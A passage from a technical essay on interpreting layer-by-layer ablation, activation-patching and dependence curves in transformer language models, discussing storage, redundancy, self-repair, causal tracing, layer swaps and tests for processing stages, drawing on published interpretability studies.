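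The researcher runs the CN Tower prompt and restores the Eiffel Tower state at the word "Tower", one depth at a time. Before layer 5, restoring it does nothing because the state at that word is the same in both runs. From layer 5 to layer 19, restoring it brings back "Paris" completely, and from layer 20 on it is too late to have any effect. The stream-patching curve is therefore 0, then 1 for fifteen layers, then 0 again, even though layers 6 to 19 don't change the city. An ablation curve for the same model would be 1 at layers 5 and 20 and 0 everywhere else. As with the steered emotion that some layers wrote and later ones read, only the edges of the patching plateau are informative.

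*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports a real case of storage. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. One part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At layer 12, at the token where the model had just written this bit, they changed the part of the stream that encodes it without changing the text. The model then applied the next move to the altered bit in 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. In the first version, cutting a single attention link at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. The stream therefore carried the altered bit for about ten layers before the model used it, so an edit at most of the layers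 in between would probably work about as well.

Storage may also explain the common practice of steering several adjacent layers at once. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes. They first steered at each layer separately and measured how far this moved the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. Because the effect was spread over neighbouring layers, they then steered the five adjacent layers with the largest summed effect together. These were layers 11 to 15 for deception and 6 to 10 for the other two behaviours.

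Storage in the residual stream should produce this kind of spread. A vector added at layer 8 is still largely in the stream at layer 9, so adding it at either layer should have much the same effect, even if few layers write or read the property. The block's width is not evidence about the model either, because Bajwa and Poesio chose to steer five layers. Steering all five at once is also a stronger intervention than it looks, because they scaled each layer's vector to cover the whole average distance between transcripts with and without the behaviour. If the stream preserves each addition, the five together would push the state about five times that distance.

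### Redundancy

Redundancy can also flatten a curve. In the earlier case, layers 9 and 14 each write the city and either copy is enough, so ablating one layer has no effect but ablating both destroys the answer. A researcher who saw only the single-layer ablation curve, which is flat at zero, might conclude that many layers each contribute too little to detect, when only two layers write the city.

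The same logic applies to a mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues describe. Silencing one hemisphere's planning region had only a passing effect, but silencing both had a lasting one. They list three ways the brain could have maintained the activity before a movement. One hemisphere could sustain it through its own internal dynamics, the two could hold it redundantly, or each could depend on the other. The results pointed to a mixture of the last two.

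The parallel is limited because the silenced hemisphere recovered with help from the other one, whereas an ablated layer runs only once per pass and can't be restored. Only later layers can respond to the ablation. Suppose that layer 9 writes the city to the stream, and layer 14 writes it only if it is missing. Ablating layer 9 makes layer 14 write the city, and ablating layer 14 changes nothing because layer 9 has already written it. The curve is flat at zero here too, but layer 14 plays no part in the answer on an ordinary run.

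### A serial chain

To complete the prompt "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the", a model might retrieve the country at layer 8 and the currency at layer 13. Ablating layer 8 would then destroy the answer completely, because layer 13 would have no country to work from. Ablating layer 13 would have the same effect, because the stream would contain France but no currency.

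A model could compute an answer in sixteen steps, one in each layer from 5 to 20, with each step needing the result of the one before. Ablating any one of these layers would then have an effect of 1, so the curve would be a plateau at full height. The steps could also fall into three stages, in layers 5 to 9, 10 to 14 and 15 to 20, and the curve would not show the boundaries. So a system with a clear division of labour across layers, in which no layer can stand in for another, gives the same flat curve that researchers usually associate with no division of labour.

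Long chains of this kind are probably rare in language models, at least for recalling facts. Breaking one link would disrupt everything after it, but the experiments on compensation described below mostly found that ablating a layer had limited effects downstream. Shorter chains inside a longer plateau are harder to rule out.

### True spreading

The layers might also each do part of the computation. In the simplest case, each of the sixteen layers adds one sixteenth of the logit difference that favours "Paris", so ablating any one of them removes one sixteenth of that difference.

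Gradual refinement gives a less obvious result. Let $h$ measure progress towards the answer, from 0 to 1, and let each layer close a fifth of the remaining gap:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + 0.2\,(1 - h_\ell)$$

After sixteen layers the gap is $0.8^{16}$, so $h$ is about 0.97. Ablating any one layer leaves fifteen layers and a gap of $0.8^{15}$, so $h$ always drops by 0.007 and the ablation curve is exactly flat. But the layers did not contribute equally. The first added 0.2, about 28 times the drop from ablating it, and the last added only 0.007. Ablating the first layer has so little effect because every later layer then has a larger gap to close and adds 25% more than it otherwise would.

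### Comparing single and joint ablations

The arrangements differ in how the single-layer effects compare with the effect of ablating all sixteen layers together:

| Arrangement | Effect of ablating one layer | Sum of the 16 single effects | Effect of ablating all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1 at layers 5 and 20, otherwise 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Serial chain | 1 | 16 | 1 |
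| Equal shares | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual refinement | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.97 |

A sum of single-layer effects close to the joint effect suggests that the layers contribute separately. A much larger sum suggests that the layers depend on one another, and a much smaller one suggests that they can compensate for one another. The height of a plateau is therefore more informative than its width. As with windows, the comparison needs an additive score such as the logit difference. A plateau that contains both dependent and redundant layers could also give a sum close to the joint effect by coincidence.

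The sum does not show which layers duplicate one another. Ablating pairs would show that layers 9 and 14 do, but it would miss three layers that each hold a copy, because ablating any two leaves the third copy intact. A 32-layer model has 4,960 groups of three layers, so testing them all takes a lot of compute.

### Layers that compensate

The best-known evidence that later layers make up for an ablated one comes from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla, on factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was its direct effect, measured with the logit lens as how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred word. The second was how much that logit changed when they replaced the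 layer's output with its output on other prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct effect alone would, even though it also deprives later layers of input. Outside the late layers, the two measures were poorly correlated. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and remeasured every layer's direct effect. In their main example, ablating attention at layer 18 made attention at layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less.

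The researchers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. Compensation evidently doesn't require dropout. The compensation was incomplete, since ablation still lowered the preferred word's logit on average.

These results suggest that a low, flat stretch in an ablation curve may reflect partly redundant layers rather than work spread over the whole stretch. Layer 18 had a large direct effect, but ablating it understated that effect because layer 20 compensated for part of the loss. However, McGrath and colleagues call their individual examples largely anecdotal, and they could not tell whether layer 20 only supported the final word or also replaced information that other layers would have used. Separating these possibilities would take ablations of several layers at once.

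Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, a smaller disturbance than removing a whole layer. They define self-repair as the part of the loss that never reaches the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's logit and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$.

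Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, meaning that the rest of the model partly compensated when the head was removed. The amount varied widely between words. On some, the model did not compensate at all, and on others it did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing them. An average ablation effect close to zero can therefore come from large losses on some prompts and large gains on others, so the researcher has to look at individual prompts.

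Part of this repair involves no layer taking over at all. Before a model converts its final state into logits, it divides the state by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm or, in a simpler form, RMSNorm. Removing a head's output usually makes the state smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. For a head whose output feeds only into the final state, Rushing and Nanda derive

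$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the divisor falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The change is then $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% rescaling has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

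Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to this rescaling. Most of the rest would have to come from later components, including small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt. The rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. On the words where one head in a small model mattered most, setting its output to zero shrank the divisor every time, while replacing its output with its output on unrelated text did so 91% of the time. Zeroing a head that supports the correct word can raise that word's logit.

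They discuss a speculative explanation for self-repair called iterative inference, in which each layer nudges the running estimate towards a better prediction. This is the gradual-refinement hypothesis, and it predicts self-repair because, as the toy model above shows, a layer that closes part of the remaining gap does more when the gap is larger.

### Repair as a reaction or a standing opposition

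Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components oppose an earlier one all the time, and that ablating the earlier one only removes what they were opposing. On their account the word "repair" is misleading, because it suggests that a later component detects a loss and responds to it.

Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the score and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 times whatever the earlier one adds, so the clean score is 0.6. Ablating the earlier neuron lowers the score by 0.6, but its direct effect was 1. The calculation above would therefore give a self-repair of 0.4, even though the later neuron has no copy of the information and has not taken over the earlier neuron's function.

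Ahmad and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask four models whether a statement is true. In each model they identified one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They paired every true statement with a false one that differs in a single attribute. Then, instead of only deleting the core's signal, they varied it by degrees. If $a$ is a core neuron's activation on the statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner, setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

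$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values for the two statements, and −1 gives it the value it has for the other statement.

On this scale, ordinary ablation applies an uncontrolled dose. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3 for the true statement, well past the partner's value, but +3 for the false one, which strengthens the signal that ablation was supposed to remove. With activations of 3.5 and 2.5, the doses would be −6 and +6. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the founding studies of self-repair measured compensation at uncontrolled doses like these, which differ from prompt to prompt. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

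The experiment's main question was how later components respond as the dose changes. A backup that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal is weak enough and rise after that. A standing opposition should change in proportion:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $E$ is the component's contribution to the verdict, $\text{own}$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the link. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which makes them counterweights, and in 16 it was positive, so they pass the core's signal on. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to three doses and then predicted the response at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance there, depending on the model. The size of $\gamma$ could also be anticipated,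 in rank order, from how well the core's output lines up with the weights through which a later unit reads the stream. That is a property of the network before any experiment. In GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence against a switch in most of the units they tested, but narrower evidence against redundancy in general. They used only one kind of question, with a one-word answer, and chose units whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The straight line also holds only between doses of −1 and 1, and some units did not fit, including three of the ten heads.

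Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling by normalization explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited, while Rushing and Nanda had estimated that it might explain 30%. Both figures may be right, because they come from different interventions on different components. Removing a head, as Rushing and Nanda did, usually shrinks the final state, but exchanging a neuron's value for its partner's, as Ahmad and colleagues did, need not shrink it much.

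Only a spare copy is redundancy in the sense that matters for locating an operation, and further ablations can distinguish it from a counterweight. Ablating a spare copy alone does nothing, but ablating it together with the original destroys the answer. In the toy example, ablating the counterweight alone raises the score from 0.6 to 1, and ablating both it and the earlier neuron is no worse than ablating the earlier neuron alone.

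### Flat curves near zero

Patching curves can also be flat near zero. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) gave models 300 questions from transport, medicine and finance, each followed by a right or a wrong answer. He copied the stream at one layer from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run and measured how much of the right answer's logit this restored. In LLaMA-2 13B, average recovery was about zero at every depth and for every type of question. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 for questions that depend on a specialist rule and −0.06 for neutral ones, but recovery was not consistently concentrated in any band of layers.

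Marín writes that his test can't distinguish distributed processing from a localized process that it failed to detect, and he names three experiments that could help. Patching spans of several layers would detect an effect that needs more than one clean layer. Intervening on particular directions would help if the rest of the copied state interferes with the part that matters. Resample ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input, would test whether the model needs a layer rather than whether one clean state is enough.

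Marín is right to be cautious, and the null result may be even weaker than he suggests. The standard deviation across questions was about 1, so the curve is flat only on average. He also describes the answers as single tokens. If the two runs differed only in their last token, copying the stream at that position would have the same effect as copying it at every position, and the recovery would be 1 at every layer. The average was near zero, which suggests that the patch missed some of the difference between the runs. His sample questions have answers of a sentence or two, so this could happen if the patch covered only one position.

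A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, did give a flat curve near 1, but Marín excluded the model after tracing the result to a fault in the patching code, which had inserted nearly finished states at every layer. The warning sign was that average recovery exceeded 1, reaching 1.38 for one type of question.

Shih and colleagues report a contrast that is just as easy to over-interpret. Alongside the task with moves, they gave two ordinary models ten worked examples of a language task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, with the answers shuffled. They then copied in the final token's state from a run with correct examples. Copying it after one early layer gave 1.4% of the reference effect in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama. Copying it after that layer and every later one gave the reference effect itself, and the models chose the target answer on all 64 test prompts.

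Copying the state after every later layer would make the model answer as it does with correct examples even if only one of those layers mattered, because the copy includes the last layer, whose state at the final token determines the next word. The result is therefore not evidence that the task is spread over all the later layers. The failure of the one-layer patch shows only that the final token's state at that early layer isn't enough. Attention in later layers may still fetch the task from the shuffled examples, which the patch didn't change. Shih and colleagues, who were testing what steering vectors do, say the relevant state may be elsewhere, spread over several activations or built later. Copying the state after one layer at a time would narrow this down by showing whether recovery jumps from near 0 to near 1 between two adjacent layers or climbs slowly over twenty.

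Their task with moves provides better evidence of spreading, because they tested components both separately and together. In the version where one attention link carried 94% of the edit's effect, a single layer did nearly all the updating. In the other version, which differs only in the rule for updating the bit, cutting any single component removed at most 24% of the effect, while cutting four attention links together removed 69%. The edited bit was equally compact in both versions, since one or two directions in a stream of 3,584 dimensions were enough to change it. So a model can store a value in one place and still use several components to update it. But because only four links account for about two thirds of the effect, this result fits an operation shared by a few scattered components better than a refinement to which every layer contributes.

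## What two peaks show

A curve with one peak around layer 6 and another around layer 22 looks like the trace of a pipeline, in which the model does one thing early, leaves the result in the residual stream, and does something else with it later. Real sequences can produce this shape. In the storage example, one layer wrote the city and another read it fifteen layers later, so ablating one layer at a time gave exactly two peaks. But a researcher can also get two peaks for other reasons:

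- The curve may combine two token positions, if the intervention matters at one word in early layers and at another word in late layers.
- It may average two kinds of prompt, each with a single peak at a different depth.
- It may add up two kinds of component, with attention mattering most at one depth and MLPs at another.
- The peaks may be noise. If the heights at 32 layers were independent random numbers, each of the 30 layers with a neighbour on either side would exceed both neighbours one time in three, so the curve would have about ten small peaks.

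### The early and late sites of causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The model gave the right word an average probability of 27.0%, and noise on the subject lowered this to 8.5%. They then restored one clean state at a time, for each token and layer. The average effect was large in two regions, which they call the early site and the late site. The early site is at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and the late site is at the last token of the prompt in the final layers.

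The late site would appear in any model on any task, because the final state at the last token determines the prediction. Meng and colleagues therefore call it unsurprising and treat the early site as their discovery.

The grid becomes a single curve if the researcher takes the largest value in each column, as Hase and colleagues do. A small example shows how this step can create two peaks. A ten-layer model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher adds noise to "Eiffel" and "Tower". Layers 0 and 1 combine the two words and write the city at "Tower", with each layer doing half of the work. Layers 4 to 7 each copy a quarter of the city to "of". No other layer affects the answer, and contributions to the score add up. The researcher restores the clean stream at the input of one layer:

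| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore "Tower" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore "of" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger of the two | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore both | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At layer 5, for example, restoring "Tower" gives 0.75 because layer 4 has already copied its quarter from the noisy state. The third row has two peaks with a dip at layer 6, which is in the middle of the copying. Layers 2, 3, 8 and 9 do nothing, though the peaks could be misread as the model working in layers 2 to 4, pausing, and working again in layers 8 and 9. The dip appears because the copying leaves part of the city at each token, so neither token is enough by itself. Restoring both tokens together removes it. If a single layer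 did all the copying, the third row would stay at 1 from layer 2 onwards, so the number of peaks depends on how many layers share the copying.

Meng and colleagues also restored layer outputs instead of the whole stream, which avoids this problem. Restoring single outputs had negligible effects, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. For MLPs, the best window was centred on layer 17 at the last token of the subject and raised the right word's probability from 8.5% to 15.0%. For attention, it was centred on layer 32 at the last token of the prompt and raised the probability to 16.5%. Attention at the subject's last token added only 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals show that noise does not explain either peak. The two peaks therefore belong to different components at different tokens. A curve that combined both components and took the maximum over tokens would show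 only the two depths.

Meng and colleagues also restored the stream at the subject's last token while freezing the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. So an early clean state helps mainly by giving the middle MLPs the right input, and in higher layers the stream already contains those MLPs' output. Freezing attention at that token instead produced no such transition.

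The two peaks are good evidence that MLPs in the middle layers process the subject and attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They are weaker evidence for a sharply bounded retrieval stage. Meng and colleagues suggest that the middle MLPs accumulate information about the subject, and they conjecture that the model could store a fact equally well in any one of them. They see no special role for the order of these layers. On that account, the early peak marks a region of interchangeable layers where processing resembles gradual refinement.

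Individual facts also fit the two-site pattern less closely than the average does. Noise lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.5 percentage points. The best fixed MLP window recovered 35% of that loss, but when Meng and colleagues picked the best MLP window separately for each fact, the average recovery was 82%. For attention, the two figures are 43% and 59%. The per-fact figures are inflated because they come from picking the best of hundreds of combinations of token and layer. Still, the wider gap for MLPs suggests that the early site varies more from fact to fact than the late one.

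Meng and colleagues also found both sites in GPT-J, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and smaller versions of GPT-2, although the peak layers differed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports them in four more models. Two of these, LLaDA and Dream, are masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Only the early site counts as a replication, since the late one was bound to appear. The 2026 study used the same tracing procedure, so its tracing results can't resolve Zhang and Nanda's concern that noise may distort the curve, but it also found the early site with a gradient-based method and by disabling MLPs.

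### Deleting and swapping layers

The other well-known case has its peaks at the two ends of the network. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer in turn (a zero ablation) or swapped it with its neighbour in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In a swap, layer 11 might run before layer 10, for example. Using a million tokens of ordinary text, they measured how often the altered model still ranked the same word first and how far its output distribution had moved from the original (the KL divergence).

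The models kept 72% to 95% of their top predictions under these interventions, except in the layers at the ends. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In both catastrophic cases, the models spread their probability over many words instead of settling on one wrong word.

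Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector. They describe its output as depending only on the current token, although its attention can in principle read earlier ones. If they are right, the first peak shows that every later layer relies on the stream as the first layer leaves it, but not that the first layer does the most important part of any particular task.

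An earlier deletion experiment found only one peak, at the first layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, deleted the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time. Only the first was crucial, and deleting any other layer, including the last, barely increased the loss. They note that a previous study of image classifiers with skip connections also found the first layer exceptionally important.

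Lad and colleagues also tested Pythia 6.9B, so the second peak must depend on the type of intervention or how its effect is scored. When the last layer is deleted, the output matrix receives the state left by the second-to-last layer. When the last two layers are swapped, it receives a state that the second-to-last layer altered after the last layer had finished preparing it. The model may therefore be able to do without the last layer, but not to have another layer run after it. The scores also differ, since Belrose and colleagues measured how well the model predicted real text, while Lad and colleagues measured how far its predictions departed from its predictions before the intervention. A model can change many of its predictions without predicting much worse on average.

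Even two kinds of swap can give different results. *No Free Swap* (2026) distinguishes exchanging two layers from overwriting one layer's weights with a copy of the other's. In Qwen3-8B, the damage from overwriting differed by a median factor of 1.48 depending on which layer of the pair was overwritten. Treating "sensitivity to swapping" as a single property of a layer is therefore risky.

### The evidence for four stages

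Based on these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues hypothesize that language models in general perform inference in four stages. The sensitivity curve is low throughout the middle of the network, so it can at most distinguish the two ends from the middle. The boundary between the two middle stages has to come from other evidence.

Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization, in which the model joins pieces of words and names into whole units. If early layers do this, they should attend mostly to nearby tokens. They do in the GPT-2, Phi and Pythia models, and the preference fades gradually with depth. The researchers also found individual attention heads that seem to join words. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information to the last token of a long word, which attends most strongly to the word's first token. Ordinary runs of tokens didn't show this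 pattern. The head is evidence that some joining happens in early layers, but the preference for nearby tokens fades too gradually to show at which layer the stage ends.

In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds up representations of meaning. The evidence comes from a linear probe that judges whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaks near the middle layers, but the peak is small, since accuracy ranges only from roughly 52% to 63% on this two-choice task.

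Prediction ensembling comes next. The logit lens gives a spread-out distribution over next words until about the middle of the model, then a steadily narrower one. Prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a small set of words and leave the rest almost unchanged, start to appear around the same depth. Lad and colleagues see this as the point where the model begins to turn features into a choice of words.

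But the logit lens may exaggerate the change. Belrose and colleagues showed that it is often unreliable, partly because layers encode the same information differently. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions were off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Their tuned lens first applies a trained linear translation to each layer's state, and its predictions tend to improve smoothly from one layer to the next. They also found that in Pythia 6.9B, every layer's addition to the stream pointed at least slightly against the direction of increasing loss in at least 95% of cases. Both results fit gradual refinement better than a switch at the midpoint. The evidence from prediction neurons is harder to dismiss, because Lad and colleagues identified them from the model's weights without using the lens on any text.

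The last stage, residual sharpening, has the most varied support. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular words, increase sharply near the end and outnumber prediction neurons in the final few layers. The norm of the MLP outputs also grows, peaking in the final layers of all 16 models for which Lad and colleagues measured it. When they ran blocks of five layers twice, repeating a block from the second half of the network narrowed the output distribution, and repeating one at 80% to 90% of depth improved benchmark scores. Intervening on the supposed operation therefore had the effect that sharpening predicts, but more than one layer contributes to the sharpening, and the experiment doesn't show where it begins.

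To support the claim that the stages are separate blocks, Lad and colleagues compared the representations at every pair of layers with a similarity measure called CKA. In several models, neighbouring layers formed blocks with similar representations. However, a few unusual dimensions can produce the boundaries between such blocks. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 12B with a different similarity measure and found a break at layer 4, where two dimensions with very large variance first appear. Without those two dimensions, the representations changed smoothly with depth. Repeating the CKA comparison without such dimensions would show whether the blocks that Lad and colleagues found also depend on them.

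Lad and colleagues write that the boundaries between their stages are approximate, that several stages may take place within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. Their stages therefore describe what kind of work is most common at a given depth, which is weaker than a processing stage in the strict sense because that needs boundaries. Two of their measures, local attention and suppression neurons, are also consistent with the overlapping-operations hypothesis.

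### The last layer and universality

The difference between Pythia and GPT-2 at the last layer makes it harder to use the two-peaked curve as evidence for universal stages. If the second peak marks residual sharpening, the GPT-2 models should either lack that stage or perform it in a way that doesn't depend on layer order. If GPT-2 does sharpen its predictions like the others, as its suppression neurons and output norms suggest, then a model can have the stage without the peak. This second possibility seems more likely, because the neurons and norms are similar across model families while the swap results differ. In that case, the peak at the end of Pythia's curve is not evidence for the stage.

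Some other property of the last layers must then explain the peak. Lad and colleagues compared components' outputs before and after a swap. In the second half of GPT-2 XL, the attention layers' outputs become increasingly similar, so it matters less which layer runs first. In Pythia 1.4B, the outputs become nearly unrelated. Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 XL has room for redundancy because it spreads about the same number of parameters over 48 layers, compared with 24 in Pythia 1.4B. The number of layers can't be the whole reason, since GPT-2 small has only 12 layers and its family also withstood the swap. Pythia also runs attention and the MLP in parallel within a layer, whereas GPT-2 runs one after the other. Lad and colleagues did not isolate which difference matters.

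Universality weakens again in models less like language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studies tabular foundation models, which predict missing values in tables, and finds them considerably more sensitive to layer swaps than language models. The paper takes their blocks of similar layers as a sign of stages, but argues that these stages are distributed differently over depth and gives them different names. Universality may then only mean that networks of this type tend to have groups of similar layers, though the position and function of each group may vary.

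### Checking that there are two peaks

A researcher who finds a two-peaked curve should first plot a separate curve for each token position and for each kind of component. If she intervened on the residual stream, she can discount a peak at the last token of the prompt, since the curve has to rise there. Restoring both positions together, as in the small grid, shows whether the dip between the peaks only reflects information moving from one token to another.

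Comparing individual prompts can help show whether two peaks come from two processing stages or two kinds of prompt. If half the prompts depend on layer 6 and the others on layer 22, prompts with a large effect at one layer have a small effect at the other, so the two effects correlate negatively across prompts. If every prompt uses both layers, we wouldn't expect a negative correlation. Some prompts are easier to disturb at every layer, which raises the correlation and can hide a mixture of prompt types, so the researcher should also look at a sample of individual curves.

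She also needs a control that carries no relevant information. Patching experiments can replace the copied activation with random noise, much as steering experiments use random vectors. *Beyond Importance* (2026) replaced the output of one component on 500 factual prompts and computed an index of how strongly the model's answer depended on it. For an MLP in the first layer, the index was 0.181 when the replacement came from a matched factual prompt and 0.101 when it was Gaussian noise. For attention in layer 9, it was 0.044 and 0.033, with overlapping confidence intervals. If a layer curve peaked at those two places, much of its height would come from disturbing the component at all. Replacing the first-layer MLP's output with its output from an unrelated name-completion task gave 0.196, so a peak there would be weak evidence of processing specific to facts.

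The remaining possibility is that the dip between the peaks is noise. Suppose a curve has peaks of 0.30 and 0.28, a low point of 0.22 somewhere in the 15 layers between them, and a standard error of 0.03 at each layer. If those 15 layers all had a true effect of 0.28 and independent errors, the lowest measurement would average about 0.23, so the dip is about what chance would produce. As with a single peak, using the same data to choose the layers and to compare them exaggerates the difference.

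A better test compares the curve with the best curve that has only one peak. For each candidate peak layer, the researcher finds the closest curve that never falls before that layer and never rises after it, and keeps the best of these fits. The misfit is

$$T = \min_{f\ \text{single-peaked}}\ \sum_{\ell} \left(\bar E_\ell - f_\ell\right)^2$$

where $\bar E_\ell$ is the average effect at layer $\ell$. To find out how large $T$ gets by chance, she shifts every prompt's curve by the same amount at each layer, so that their average equals the single-peaked fit. She then draws prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the average and its misfit, and repeats this a few thousand times. If only 1% of these samples have a misfit as large as the original, one peak is a poor description of the curve. Drawing whole prompts matters because the errors at neighbouring layers are usually correlated.

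The dip test, which John and Pamela Hartigan published in 1985, is a common alternative. It checks whether a sample of observations comes from a distribution with one peak, so the researcher can't apply it to the effect curve itself, whose heights are not counts, but could apply it to a list of the layers at which each prompt's effect is largest. Two clusters in that list could come from two kinds of prompt, or from two real stages whose effects are so similar that either may be larger on a given prompt. The correlation between the effects at the two layers helps to decide between these explanations.

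## Testing for stages by how layers depend on one another

Resampling can show whether a curve has two real peaks, but not whether the layers under a peak work together. In a nearly decomposable network, stages would appear as blocks of layers that depend strongly on one another. To look for these blocks, a researcher can remove one layer's output and record how much each later layer's output changes.

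### The dependence matrix

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this for several language models. They first run the model normally and store its residual stream. Then they take what layer $s$ added out of the input to a later layer $\ell$ and recompute layer $\ell$ alone. With $u_\ell(h)$ for what layer $\ell$ writes when its input is $h$, the relative change is

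$$D(s,\ell)=\frac{\lVert u_\ell(h_\ell)-u_\ell(h_\ell-u_s)\rVert}{\lVert u_\ell(h_\ell)\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that layer $\ell$ writes the same thing without layer $s$'s contribution, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as layer $\ell$'s normal output. In the Eiffel Tower example, $D(9,14)$ would be large if layer 14 amplifies a city that layer 9 wrote, and small if layer 14 looks the city up itself. The results for all pairs form a matrix with a row for each layer removed and a column for each later layer.

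They also use a version in which they skip layer $s$ and let every later layer respond, so the resulting skip matrix includes indirect effects. If layer 5 reads only from layer 4, and layer 4 only from layer 3, then skipping layer 3 changes layer 5, but removing layer 3's contribution from layer 5's input does not. A chain of cleanly separated stages could therefore produce effects throughout the skip matrix, so direct removal is the better test for boundaries between stages.

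### Two networks with the same curve

The table covers two six-layer networks, A and B. For each layer, it lists the change in every later layer, in order of depth. The height of the layer-sensitivity curve at that layer is the sum of these changes.

| Layer removed | Changes in later layers, network A | Changes in later layers, network B | Curve height in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.6 |
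| 2 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In network A, layers 1 to 3 form a block that affects the rest of the network only through the link from layer 3 to layer 4. In network B, every layer affects all later layers about equally, so there is no block, but the two networks have identical curves. The curve is made by adding the matrix's 15 entries into five totals, so many different matrices give the same curve.

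A second curve, showing how much each layer depends on all earlier ones, would distinguish A from B but not every pair of networks that share the first curve. For example, raising network B's entries for layers 1→4 and 2→5 by 0.05 and lowering those for 1→5 and 2→4 by the same amount would change neither curve.

### Bands and blocks

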